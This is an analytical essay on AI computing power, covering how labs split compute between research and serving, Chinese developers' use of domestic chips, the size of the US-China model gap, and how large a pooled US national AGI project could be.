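The five add up to about 6.1 million H100e, or 30% of the 20.2 million that Epoch AI estimates chipmakers had sold by then. Epoch AI has separately concluded that most AI computing power probably doesn't go to frontier developers. The ranges for Google DeepMind and Meta are wide because their parent companies also use chips for cloud customers and other products. The estimate for OpenAI has a firmer basis because the company has disclosed its power capacity, which was 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025.

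OpenAI's spending in 2024 gives the clearest picture of how a laboratory divides its computing capacity. Epoch AI estimates that the company spent $5 billion on computing for research and development (R&D) and $1.8 billion on serving users. About $500 million of the R&D money paid for the final training runs of released models. The rest went on experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models. These totals come from documents that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, so they include a forecast for the last quarter. They leave out what Microsoft spent on running OpenAI's models in its own products.

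Final training runs also took a minority of the R&D computing budget at two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, used the documents that both companies published when they sold shares in Hong Kong. The share was 22.6% at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, compared with 9.6% at OpenAI. MiniMax's figure depends heavily on a guess about one video model, and it drops to 12.2% without the company's video models. These are shares of spending. Final runs probably account for a somewhat larger share of the computation performed, because experiments leave chips idle more often than a long run does.

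By 2025 OpenAI was dividing its computing power about equally between R&D and serving users. If a tenth of the R&D half still went to final training runs, those runs would use an average of 87,000 H100e over the year, or 5% of the company's total. If that whole year's allocation went to a single 100-day run, the run could use over 300,000 H100e.

The size of the final training run is a poor guide to a laboratory's effort. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used less computation for GPT-5's final run than for GPT-4.5's, even though the company's R&D computing budget was due to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025.

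### What clusters of four sizes can train

The table applies the training equation to four sizes of cluster, each running for 100 days at 35% utilisation.

| Capacity | A machine of about this size | Training work (FLOP) | A known model for comparison (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 H100e | DeepSeek's cluster for V3 | 6 × 10²⁴ | DeepSeek-V3, about 3.3 × 10²⁴ |
| 25,000 H100e | Equinox, planned at Argonne | 7.6 × 10²⁵ | GPT-4o, 1–5 × 10²⁵ |
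| 81,000 H100e | Huawei's Horinger site | 2.4 × 10²⁶ | GPT-4.5, about 1–5 × 10²⁶ |
| 1.1 million H100e | Colossus 2 in June 2026 | 3.3 × 10²⁷ | Grok 3, about 4 × 10²⁶ |

The range for GPT-4o is Epoch AI's. I calculated the range for GPT-4.5 from Epoch AI's estimate that OpenAI used 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days, again at 35% utilisation. The largest cluster could do about eight times the computation used to train Grok 3. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) identifies Grok 3 as the first model estimated to pass 10²⁶ FLOP and forecasts about 30 such models by the start of 2027.

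These are upper limits, because they assume that the whole machine does nothing else for 100 days. A programme with 25,000 H100e and no users might spend 10% of its computing time each year on final runs, the share of its R&D budget that OpenAI spent on them in 2024. That is equivalent to about 36 days on the full machine, or 2.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, only a little more than GPT-4 needed. Raising the share to 20% would double the computing available for the final run but leave less for the experiments meant to improve it.

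### What a small programme loses besides size

A small cluster slows the search for a good design. Methods that help a small model often fail in a large one, so developers try them at several sizes. A test using 1% of the training compute of Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 would need about 2.4 × 10²³ FLOP. At 35% utilisation, a team with 2,000 H100e could finish one such test every four days. With 25,000 it could finish three a day, and with 1.1 million about 140.

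A larger cluster speeds up research, but less than in proportion to its size. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) point out in *TasteVal*, a benchmark of how well AI systems choose experiments, that more chips allow more experiments in each round, but only more time allows more rounds of learning from the results. A team that runs 140 experiments today still has to wait for the results before it can plan better experiments.

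Reinforcement learning also uses chips inefficiently. In this stage a model attempts many problems, software scores the attempts, and training makes the successful kinds more likely. Chips spend most of their time generating attempts, which leaves much of their arithmetic speed unused. Denain and Wu assume 15–35% utilisation for ordinary training. For reinforcement learning they give two lower ranges, 5–20% and 1–10%, so they seem unsure how low it is.

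At 5% utilisation, 2,000 H100e could generate about 9 trillion tokens in 100 days with a model that has 49 billion active parameters. That is plenty for short mathematics problems. But a long software task might take a million tokens per attempt, which would allow about 9 million attempts in total, shared among all kinds of task and all versions of the method. The largest cluster in the table could make about 5 billion such attempts.

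A research programme without users may also lack good problems to train on. Nathan Lambert suggests in *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (Interconnects, 2026) that closed laboratories could pull ahead by training directly on feedback from their users.

A small programme rarely has enough computing power for a second attempt at a large training run. A model's error sometimes jumps during training, and engineers then have to go back to an earlier checkpoint or change the design. A run of Kimi K3's size would occupy 25,000 H100e for about a month, and repeating it after a failure near the end would mean another month without experiments. A company with 1.1 million H100e could do the same run on about 2% of its chips, and could train two versions at once in case one failed.

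Stable designs are more valuable when chips are scarce. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the report on the latest main model series from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, describes a method that widens the path carrying information between layers. With earlier versions of the method, training often became unstable as the number of layers grew. DeepSeek fixed this by restricting how the layers mix their signals, so that the signals can't keep growing. The method adds 6.7% to the time of a pipeline stage, which is worthwhile if it prevents even one failed run.

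### DeepSeek-V3 and the $5.6 million figure

DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, is still the usual example of doing more with fewer chips. DeepSeek trained it on 2,048 H800s in under two months, using 2.79 million chip-hours, which would cost $5.6 million at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. The model has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion for each token, and it trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. By the rule of six, the run took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so DeepSeek got about 33% of the chips' peak 16-bit speed.

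The $5.6 million, which many people took as the cost of developing the model, covered only the official training run, according to DeepSeek's own report. It left out earlier research and experiments on architectures, algorithms and data, as well as salaries and the chips themselves, which would have cost about $60 million at $30,000 each. If DeepSeek divided its R&D computing as MiniMax, Z.ai and OpenAI did, the computing bill for the whole project would have been $25–58 million. That is still a small fraction of OpenAI's $5 billion in the same year, though OpenAI's sum paid for many models.

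### How programmes save computing power

The largest saving comes from mixture-of-experts models. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters but uses only 49 billion for each token, and was trained on 33 trillion tokens. The rule of six puts its training compute at 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, less than half of GPT-4's total. Training on the same text with every parameter active would have taken 33 times as much computation.

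The true saving is smaller than 33-fold, because a model that used all 1.6 trillion parameters would learn more from the same text. Sparse models also need less arithmetic but no less memory. In a common setup, V4-Pro's training state would fill the memory of about 320 H100s, however few parameters are active.

Shorter number formats can reduce the arithmetic and memory a model needs. DeepSeek stores most of V4's expert parameters in 4 bits. On current chips this saves only memory, because multiplying 4-bit by 8-bit numbers is no faster than multiplying two 8-bit numbers. *DeepSeek-V4* estimates that future chips could do this mixed multiplication a third more efficiently. DeepSeek also sends the experts' gradients between chips in 16 bits instead of 32, which halves the traffic, and adds them up in 32 bits so rounding errors don't build up.

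Distillation trains one model to imitate another. DeepSeek does this with its own models, first training separate specialist models in areas such as mathematics and coding. A single model then generates its own answers and is trained to bring its probability for each next token closer to the specialists' probabilities. A programme short of chips can train the specialists one after another on modest clusters. Developers can also distil a competitor's model by collecting its answers, which is even cheaper and much more controversial.

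Engineers can also design the model around the chip. DeepSeek splits the experts in each layer into small waves, so that the chips can run some experts while data for others moves between chips. This made ordinary inference 1.5 to 1.73 times as fast as it was with good software that lacked the overlap. DeepSeek tested the method on both Nvidia and Huawei chips.

The report also works out how fast the links need to be. For V4-Pro, communication can hide completely behind the arithmetic if

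**peak arithmetic speed ÷ link speed ≤ 6,144 FLOP per byte**

Each gigabyte per second of link speed therefore supports about 6.1 teraflop/s of arithmetic. An Ascend 910C in Huawei's CloudMatrix sends 400 gigabytes per second, enough for about 2,500 teraflop/s, more than three times the chip's 16-bit peak. A network like Llama 3's, at 50 gigabytes per second per chip, could support only about 300 teraflop/s per chip, less than an H100 sustained while training Llama 3. So Huawei's large systems suit sparse models better than one would expect from their weak chips, at least while the traffic stays inside one system.

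Serving users more efficiently also frees chips for research. With a context of one million tokens, V4-Pro needs 27% of the arithmetic per token and 10% of the memory for stored context that the previous model, V3.2, needed.

### DeepSeek and Huawei's chips

DeepSeek launched a preview of V4 in April 2026. It had adapted the model for Huawei's chips, having previously relied on Nvidia's (Reuters, *DeepSeek Previews AI Model to Run on Huawei Chips*, 2026). The adaptation doesn't show which chips DeepSeek used to train V4. Reuters later reported some training on Huawei's Ascend chips, but Huawei's statement didn't specify the stage of training (Cunningham, *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims*, 2026). The stage matters because pre-training, the long first stage on trillions of tokens, demands much more of a cluster than post-training.

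More detail came from a leak in July. The Low Down described a PDF "claiming to be the transcript" of a four-hour meeting between DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, and investors. Days later, DeepSeek told prospective investors it was suspending its next fundraising round, according to *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts* (Fan and Li, 2026). That reaction suggests the document was largely genuine, though the individual remarks are still second-hand.

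Liang reportedly said that China trails the United States in AI by 6 to 18 months, mainly because it lacks computing power, not talent (Li (2026), *DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng says China trails US AI*). According to TechNews' *DeepSeek 創辦人梁文鋒放話華為一年就可擺脫輝達，美中差距只在算力* (2026), Liang also said that DeepSeek's computing power could support only models with around 10 billion parameters. Liang presumably meant active parameters, since the smaller V4 model has 13 billion active parameters and 284 billion in total. Few people know more about the subject, but Liang was talking to people whose money would buy chips, and so had a good reason to say that chips were what DeepSeek lacked.

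The same document puts DeepSeek's allocation at about 16,000 Huawei chips, which Liang compared to 4,000 of Nvidia's Blackwells. Cunningham tested this four-to-one ratio and found that it depends on the workload. One GB300 has about twice the memory and bandwidth of an Ascend 950DT. It does the work of roughly three to five Ascends in inference and eight to ten in large training runs. For large training runs, 16,000 Ascends would therefore be equivalent to 1,600 to 2,000 GB300s.

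Cunningham estimates that such a fleet, mostly running the smaller V4 model, could handle 11–17 trillion tokens a day, and that DeepSeek's paying customers need 3–10 trillion. Serving them could take from under a fifth to about nine-tenths of the fleet. The rest could do much of DeepSeek's post-training, because most of that work runs on separate copies of a model that rarely need to exchange data.

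Other engineers have since shown that they can post-train the largest V4 model on Ascend chips. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026) describes adjusting all 1.6 trillion parameters on a CloudMatrix system. It also notes that there has been less work on training models of this size on such chips.

16,000 Ascend 950s have about the same raw computing power as 8,000 H100s. In theory, they could repeat V4-Pro's pre-training in about seven weeks at 30% utilisation with no breakdowns. There is no good evidence that DeepSeek has tried this. The Information's *DeepSeek Bets Big on Huawei Chips to Bypass U.S. Export Controls* reports that Liang expected Huawei to start delivering training chips in the fourth quarter of 2026 at the earliest, so DeepSeek probably did most of V4's pre-training on Nvidia chips.

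### Meituan's model on domestic chips

The strongest evidence for pre-training on Chinese chips comes from Meituan, best known for food delivery. Its *LongCat-2.0* describes a model with 1.6 trillion parameters, about 48 billion of them active, trained on more than 35 trillion tokens. Meituan says the training ran entirely on "AI ASIC superpods", took "millions of accelerator-days", and never had to go back to an earlier checkpoint.

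Accounts of Meituan's hardware differ. The Standard's *China's Meituan says new AI model trained on domestic chips* attributes the figure of 50,000 domestic chips to a company statement. XYZ Labs' *Meituan Trained a 1.6T-Parameter AI Model Without Nvidia GPUs* says that Meituan never officially gave a number or named the chip, and that Chinese media and online commentators inferred 50,000 Ascend 910Cs. Cunningham rules out the 910C, which has 128 gigabytes of memory, because Meituan said its chips had less than the H800's 80. That would point to the older 910B, which has 64.

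The two identifications may be compatible. A 910C has two dies with 64 gigabytes of memory each, and XYZ Labs mentions memory per die as one of the clues. If Meituan counts each die as an accelerator, its 50,000 accelerators could be 25,000 910Cs. Either way, the cluster would have roughly 19,000 H100e, which would make it a little smaller than Germany's JUPITER.

The claimed run is feasible on such a cluster. Cunningham estimates that training required about 10²⁵ FLOP, half as much as GPT-4. Assuming 30% utilisation while the cluster is working, and allowing for downtime, the run would take 1.7 million accelerator-days, or about 33 days. Average speed over the whole run, including downtime, would be about 18% of peak, compared with the 33% DeepSeek got from its H800s. Meituan's figure of "millions" suggests at least 2 million accelerator-days, which would make the average even lower.

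The resulting model is good but behind the best. In Meituan's own comparison it scores 59.5 on SWE-bench Pro, a test of repairing real software, against 58.6 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 69.2 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. Cunningham reports that it ranks much lower in outside tests, near Google's lightweight Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. Meituan has made a good case that a Chinese company can pre-train a very large model on Chinese chips. With a log of the run's duration, failures and utilisation, readers could also judge how efficiently it did so.

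Kimi K3 is a harder target. It has 2.8 trillion parameters and uses 104 billion for each token. Moonshot hasn't disclosed how much text it trained the model on, so Cunningham assumes 35 trillion tokens, the amount Meituan used, and estimates that training took about 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A cluster of 50,000 Ascend 950DTs could do this training in 49 days, with a range of 33 to 146. A programme that also ran its own experiments would need 50,000 to 100,000 of these chips for much of a year. Huawei's 2026 output of 950DTs, as forecast by Epoch AI, could supply three to six such programmes, but only if Huawei's other customers got none.

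### How far Chinese models are behind

If computing power alone decided who leads, Chinese models ought to be far behind. Most measurements put the gap at months.

| Source | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | Best open-weight model, December 2026 | 93 days |
| Epoch AI | Best open-weight models since January 2026, on average | 4 months |
| *DeepSeek-V4* | DeepSeek's own model, on reasoning | 3–6 months |
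| Liang, as reported | Chinese AI as a whole | 6–18 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Open models on public tests | 4–6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Open models on private tests | 8–10 months |

Most of the leading Chinese models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download their parameters. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) found that the first publicly available closed model to match the score of Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro on a combined index was Claude Fable 5.1, released 93 days before 3 December. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot published the parameters in November, and it grows every day until someone releases a better open model. Companies may have had private models with the same score earlier.

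Epoch AI uses a different index and finds a gap about as large as the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. *How far behind are open models?*, an older analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that the gap was about twice as long on tests whose questions were private. Developers can tune a model to a public test, deliberately or not, so the three-month figure probably understates the gap in general usefulness.

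Even a lag of eight months is so short that it is hard to explain by computing power alone. OpenAI's capacity has quadrupled each year. If capability depended only on capacity, a company 93 days behind would have about 70% as much computing power as OpenAI, and one eight months behind about 40%. Z.ai's R&D computing budget was about 4% of OpenAI's, measured over periods only a few months apart. Moonshot may spend more than Z.ai, but it is unlikely to spend the ten times more needed to reach 40%.

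According to a summary by 4o4-ai, Lambert was also surprised that closed models hadn't increased their lead over open models, given their advantage in computing power. Lambert adds that closed models tend to be more robust and useful than open ones with similar scores.

Having chips is not enough to produce a leading model. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind on Raschka's measure, although Amazon owns one of the largest AI sites in the world. Amazon may have used only a small part of its capacity for Ergo. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest score in December 2026, but a year earlier Anthropic had only about two-thirds of OpenAI's computing power.

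### Distillation, rented chips and the cost of going first

A follower can skip some experiments because the leader has already run them. Denain and Wu list several ways this can happen: ideas spread through papers and rumours, competitors study a model's behaviour or train on its answers, and sometimes it helps just to know that something is possible. If this explains the small gap, followers should be using a larger share of their R&D computing on final runs than leaders do. MiniMax does, but Z.ai's share is close to OpenAI's. The data cover only three companies and have wide margins of error, so they can't show whether this explanation is right.

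Distillation is the most disputed of these routes. Anthropic has accused MiniMax of extracting more than 13 million exchanges from Claude, more than it says DeepSeek or Moonshot took. At 2,000 tokens each, those exchanges would total 26 billion tokens, less than 0.1% of what V4-Pro trained on. That much data could matter a great deal in post-training, where good examples are expensive, but it can't replace pre-training.

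Moonshot has denied that Kimi K3 was a copy and credited its own architectural changes. 佘 (2026), in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, adds that K3.1 Pro improved on K3 even after American companies had strengthened their defences against distillation. This is evidence against the claim that Chinese progress is only distillation, but distillation may still have played a part, because defences can leak and Moonshot could have used older data. Training the same model with and without a rival's answers would measure the effect directly, but no company accused of distillation has an incentive to publish the result.

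A developer that rents chips can seem to have achieved more through ingenuity than it has. A training run the size of Kimi K3's would need about 8,000 H100 equivalents for 100 days. If Moonshot rented them abroad, as the White House science adviser alleged, K3 is good evidence of efficient design but doesn't show that a developer can manage without advanced chips.

Ingenuity also depends on computing power, since developers find most of their efficient methods by running experiments. A programme with few chips can copy a published method with little computing power, but to find a new one first, it also has to run the experiments that fail. Computing power therefore seems to matter most for taking the lead, while good engineering and other developers' ideas seem to be enough to stay within a year of the leader. If a Chinese developer with a disclosed R&D budget far below its rivals' had the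 leading model for several months, that would be strong evidence against this view.

### AI that chooses the experiments

AI systems are beginning to reduce the number of experiments that researchers need. Jaffe and Sherburn tested AI systems on eight open-ended research tasks, such as choosing pre-training data. Each system could only propose experiments and interpret the results, while a separate coding agent ran them on a single H100 for up to 40 hours. At least two of 24 experts attempted each task under the same conditions, without AI help in designing experiments, and the systems were judged against the best expert attempt.

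Claude Opus 5.5 matched the experts' results 2.3 times as efficiently (95% range 1.15 to 4.37). Its average attempt cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert's. The efficiency of the best models has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

The experiments ran one at a time, so a figure of 2.3 means reaching the same score in less than half the time on the same chip. It doesn't mean that 2,000 chips can do the work of 4,600. The tasks were also small, and solutions could be scored quickly and reliably. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four tasks, the efficiency of an earlier model, Opus 5.0, fell by half, though with so few tasks the drop could be due to chance. None of 540 solutions that the models submitted contained a component new to the research literature. The models mostly combined and adjusted known methods, which is also most of what a programme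 trying to catch up needs to do.

Large laboratories can use the same help, and they can afford more of it. At $2.50 an hour, the H100 accounted for at most $100 of the $282, so most of the money went on the AI's reasoning. Letting Opus 5.0 think for longer seemed to raise its efficiency by a further 38% and cost 53% more, but the margin of error is wide enough that there may have been no gain.

Access to the newest models could matter more. If efficiency keeps doubling every three months, a programme doing its research with AI models three months behind a rival's would need twice as much time on the same chips to match the rival's results. The penalty looks far smaller when measured by the quality of the final result after all 40 hours. That quality has taken nearly 15 months to double for the best models, so a three-month delay would lower it by about 13%.

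## How large a single national AGI project could be

If computing power matters most for leading AGI development, a government could try to take the lead by combining its companies' chips in one programme. In theory, the United States could then attempt a training run about ten times larger than the trend among private developers suggests for late 2027. The need for electricity, trial runs and security would probably remove much of that advantage.

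### Two proposals from 2024

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted a merger of this kind in "IV. The Project", part of his influential June 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He expected the US government to start considering in 2026 or 2027 whether it needed an AGI Manhattan Project, and to have one under way by 2028. AI laboratories and cloud companies would "voluntarily" join it in a joint venture, without the government having to nationalise them, much as Boeing and Lockheed Martin work for the Defense Department. A few hundred researchers would move to a secure site, and Congress would provide trillions of dollars for chips and power.

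Five months later, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC) formally recommended the idea. Its *2024 Report to Congress* (2024), which all 12 commissioners approved, makes 32 proposals, the first of which is that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. The commission defines AGI as systems at least as good as people in every area of thought, but adds that they "would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task", which is a much higher bar.

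The commission proposed authority to sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data centre companies. It also proposed a "DX" rating, the highest priority in the defence supply system, which would oblige suppliers to fill the project's orders before anyone else's. The recommendation includes no budget and doesn't specify who would own the machines.

### What has happened since

Congress has not funded such a programme, and the companies still run their chips separately. Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" in February 2025 (Gibbons 2026, *The Manhattan Project Mindset*), but his department's Genesis Mission mostly builds scientific tools.

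The government has instead sought more influence over the companies. In June 2026 President Trump signed an order asking developers to submit advanced models for a voluntary 30-day review before release. Days later he said the government might take shares in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, according to *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Senator Bernie Sanders had just proposed taking half the stock of the largest AI firms for a public fund. *Trump's AI push turns government into reviewer, warfighter supplier and possible shareholder* (Buntz, 2026) describes a second directive, on military use of commercial AI. By July the administration was deciding which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026).

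These measures give officials a say over finished models but don't pool any chips. The commission's attention seems to have moved too. USCC's *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026) has chapters on China's AI industry and on Taiwan. According to Radio Free Asia's *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026), the report's AI proposals include security checks on Chinese open-weight models in sensitive uses and a requirement that exporters prove their chip sales to China don't take capacity Americans need. That account mentions no AGI programme. Aschenbrenner's prediction could still come true, since he gave it until 2028.

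### What Apollo-level spending would buy

In July 2025, Berg and Ho published an estimate of how large a single national AGI project could be. They assumed political support and plenty of money, and asked what physical limits would allow. They were not recommending such a project or predicting that it would happen.

Berg and Ho's first calculation assumes three years of spending at the Apollo programme's peak level, with 80% of the money going on computing hardware. Apollo peaked at 0.8% of US output, equivalent to $244 billion a year in 2025. The Manhattan Project peaked at 0.4%, or $122 billion. A dollar of hardware buys 2.2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s of 16-bit speed in the first year and 30% more in each later year.

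| Year | Spending on hardware | 16-bit FLOP/s per dollar | Computing power bought |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $195 billion | 2.2 × 10¹⁰ | 4.3 million H100e |
| 2 | $195 billion | 2.9 × 10¹⁰ | 5.6 million H100e |
| 3 | $195 billion | 3.7 × 10¹⁰ | 7.3 million H100e |
| Total | $586 billion | – | 17 million H100e |

The total is 1.7 × 10²² FLOP/s. Running all of it for 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, would give 1.5 × 10²⁹ operations at peak speed. At 40% utilisation, 5.9 × 10²⁸ of those are useful. Training in 8 bits doubles that, so

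**1.7 × 10²² FLOP/s × 8.64 × 10⁶ seconds × 0.4 × 2 ≈ 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP**

The price assumption now looks cautious. It implies about $57,000 per H100e in the first year, including buildings, and $34,000 in the third. Epoch AI's June 2026 estimate for Colossus 2 works out at $32,000, although that estimate is based on typical prices. At that price, the same $732 billion would buy 23 million H100e, though a buyer that large would probably push prices up.

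### What the country will own anyway

Berg and Ho's second calculation starts with the chips American companies were already likely to buy. They valued the AI hardware in the United States in mid-2025 at $99 billion, based on Nvidia's revenue, the American share of world computing power, and depreciation over four years. They then extended the revenue trend, which added about $230 billion of hardware a year, and projected that the country would have 27 million H100e by the end of 2027.

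They convert this to around 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP in 100 days, but 27 million H100e gives 1.9 × 10²⁹ under the utilisation and 8-bit assumptions from their first calculation. That is close to their headline figure of 2 × 10²⁹, which would be about 500 times the estimate for Grok 3 and nearly 10,000 times the one for GPT-4. They add that a data centre of the size expected for 2028 could train a model about ten times larger than Aschenbrenner had estimated.

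The hardware forecast has held up well and may be too low. Nvidia's expected output for 2026 would bring total worldwide sales to about 43 million H100e. If three-quarters of that total is in the United States, the country will have about 32 million by the end of 2026. Epoch AI allows about three months between a chip's sale and its first use, so the United States should have more than 27 million in operation by spring 2027, well before Berg and Ho's date.

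Private spending was 1.4% of US output in early 2026, already above the Apollo program's level. A national project would therefore gain much more from combining chips and directing them at one goal than from the extra money.

### How much pooling would add

The table applies Berg and Ho's assumptions (100 days, 40% utilisation and 8-bit arithmetic) to several possible pools. The rows overlap because the developers rent many of their chips from the cloud companies.

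| Computing power used | H100e | FLOP in 100 days |
|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, November 2026 | 1.5 million | 1.0 × 10²⁸ |
| OpenAI, end of 2025 | 1.7 million | 1.2 × 10²⁸ |
| Largest private run in late 2027, on trend | 2.5 million | 1.7 × 10²⁸ |
| Five leading developers, end of 2025 | 6.1 million | 4.2 × 10²⁸ |
| Five largest American cloud companies, end of 2025 | 14 million | 1.0 × 10²⁹ |
| Berg and Ho's national total, end of 2027 | 27 million | 1.9 × 10²⁹ |

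The figure for the largest private run is Epoch AI's projection from November 2025. The cloud companies' figure is derived from Epoch AI's finding that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle own 71% of the world's AI computing power. Epoch AI estimates that Google alone has about 5 million H100e.

Merging the five leading developers would have given the project 3.5 times OpenAI's computing capacity at the end of 2025. Berg and Ho expected a four- to fivefold gain, equivalent to about a year of progress. At its recent growth rate, OpenAI would take about 11 months to grow 3.5-fold, by Epoch AI's estimates. Merging gives this gain only once, and afterward the project has to keep buying chips as fast as its competitors do.

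The project could not use all 6.1 million H100e for research without shutting down popular products. If all five kept half their capacity for serving users, as OpenAI did in 2025, it would have about 3 million. To use the cloud companies' full 14 million, it would also have to displace their other customers.

The chips would also be hard to combine. Google's TPUs, Amazon's Trainium and Nvidia's GPUs need different software and sit in different networks. A pooled project would more likely use one type for the main training run and the others for experiments, synthetic data and serving users.

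### Why 7.4 gigawatts is too low

Berg and Ho estimate that 27 million H100e would need 7.4 gigawatts, or about 270 watts each. They start with an H100's share of its server's power, 1,275 watts, and assume that hardware becomes 40% more efficient each year. They then add 10% for cooling and other overheads, and multiply by the 40% utilisation.

The last step, which adjusts for utilisation, is almost certainly a mistake, because a chip waiting for data still draws a good deal of power. Without it, the estimate rises to 18.5 gigawatts. The average draw might be 60–80% of that, or 11–15 gigawatts, but the power supply has to cover the peak.

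Current sites are a good test of the other assumptions. Colossus 2 has about 845 watts of IT power per H100e, Abilene about 810, and New Carlisle, with Amazon's chips, about 1,270. OpenAI's disclosed 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025 comes to about 1,090 watts per H100e, but this is a weaker check because Epoch AI worked out the number of chips from the power (*AI Chip Users Documentation*).

Berg and Ho assume about 620 watts, excluding overheads and the utilisation step. That is a quarter less than Colossus 2 needs, which is a reasonable allowance for a fleet that would include many chips made in 2027, since Epoch AI's projections for Stargate New Mexico imply only about 340 watts at the end of 2028. The true requirement is therefore about two and a half times the published one.

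The correction matters most if the project is built at a single site, which Berg and Ho examined because it is the hardest case. They point to 8.8 gigawatts of new gas power planned for 2027, which is enough for 7.4 gigawatts but less than half of 18.5. They also suggest taking power from existing plants near Abilene, Texas, or Homer City, Pennsylvania. Raising the planned supply at either site to 7.4 gigawatts would take about 2% of Texas's generating capacity or 6% of Pennsylvania's. Raising it to 18.5 gigawatts would take about 10% or 29%, respectively.

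A project spread over existing sites would avoid most of this problem, because the companies have to find power for their chips anyway. But it would have to train one model across dozens of campuses, which goes far beyond Meta's test with four buildings.

### Delays that money cannot remove

Before a very large training run, developers do smaller trials, called "derisking runs", one after another. Berg and Ho suggest that these trials help explain why GPT-4.5 took longer than OpenAI expected. With 27 million H100e, a trial at a tenth of full size would in theory take ten days, but a smaller run can't keep that many chips busy, and engineers still need time to find out what went wrong.

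Hardware failures would be a new kind of problem at this scale. Reaching 27 million H100e would take nearly 11 million chips as fast as an Nvidia Blackwell. At the per-chip failure rate of Meta's 100,000-chip job, the national run would have a failure every ten seconds. Meta's method of dropping the affected replica and continuing might still work, but nobody has tried it near this scale.

The project might also have too little text to use its computing power well. By the rule of six, a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP on the 33 trillion tokens DeepSeek used for V4-Pro would need a model with about a quadrillion active parameters, 20,000 times as many as V4-Pro. A sensible project would instead put much of its computing power into reinforcement learning and synthetic data. Utilisation in reinforcement learning may be 5–20%, which would cut the useful total to between an eighth and a half of the headline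 figure.

The original Manhattan Project also started slowly. *Situational Awareness* recounts that after Einstein's letter to President Roosevelt in 1939, the physicist Enrico Fermi waited months for $6,000 in research money. The full-scale effort began only in December 1941. Today's companies already have staff and machines, so a merger should be quicker, but someone would still have to decide who is in charge, whose design to train and which experiments to stop.

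### A war over Taiwan

Berg and Ho accept that a war over Taiwan, where TSMC has most of its factories, would make it harder to supply a national project, and that the same war might persuade the US government to start one. According to Radio Free Asia, the commission's 2026 report emphasizes the risk of a blockade, a quarantine or pressure short of open war.

A cut-off of chip deliveries would limit a project's growth more than its starting size. If deliveries stopped at the end of 2026, the United States would still have roughly 32 million H100e, more than the project in Berg and Ho's calculation would need. But the project could not easily replace broken chips or buy faster ones, and private developers could not expand either. Pooling existing chips would then be almost the only way to build a larger cluster, so a war would strengthen the case for pooling.

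### What security would cost

*America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) gives the most detailed public account of what protecting such a project would involve. Harris and Harris run Gladstone AI, a company that studies the security risks of AI, and spent a year interviewing more than 100 specialists, including former special forces soldiers and data centre builders.

They conclude that Chinese intelligence has almost certainly penetrated every leading American laboratory. Much of their evidence comes from unnamed insiders, so it is hard to check that every laboratory was penetrated, but public cases support the general concern. For example, a former Google engineer stole AI secrets for Chinese firms, and Chinese hackers obtained a key that let them read encrypted data on Microsoft's cloud.

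American data centres also depend on Chinese-made components, and Harris and Harris warn that China could use many of these for surveillance or sabotage. Moving their production to the United States would take years. Harris and Harris conclude that a national project needs a new data centre with security designed in from the start.

That requirement conflicts with pooling, which is attractive mainly because the chips are already installed and running. The project could move them into new buildings, but at Epoch AI's typical prices, land, buildings, power equipment and cooling cost $12–14 billion per gigawatt of IT power. Housing 27 million H100e would cost $200–235 billion, nearly a year of Apollo-level spending, before adding guards, shielding or specially made parts. The fastest builders have taken a little over a year to build a single gigawatt, and a secure site would presumably take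 longer.

A cheaper compromise would keep the finished model and the most valuable methods, whose theft would do the most harm, at one secure site, and leave routine experiments and older models in ordinary data centres. But the main training run needs more chips than any other job, and every site that takes part holds some of the model's parameters. The project would therefore have to limit either the size of the run or the protection of the model.

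Staff would face restrictions too. Aschenbrenner expects extreme vetting, constant monitoring, work in sealed government facilities and less freedom to leave. Harris and Harris say that a large fraction of researchers at American laboratories are Chinese nationals. Strict vetting could exclude many of them, and some of the rest might not want to work under such rules. Losing even a fifth of the best researchers could hurt the project more than the extra chips would help it.

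A project could keep its methods secret but not its existence, because satellite images would show rivals where the machines were. A single site would give a saboteur one obvious target, but using many sites would mean more staff and cables to protect.

### The case for a national project

Aschenbrenner makes the broadest case for a national project. He argues that superintelligence would be a decisive military technology, that no private company could protect it from a determined foreign state, and that no single chief executive should command it. Elected governments already control armies, he argues, and their courts, laws and legislatures have centuries of practice in limiting power. He also suggests that the Senate should confirm the project's senior officials, because Congress as a whole did not know about the Manhattan Project.

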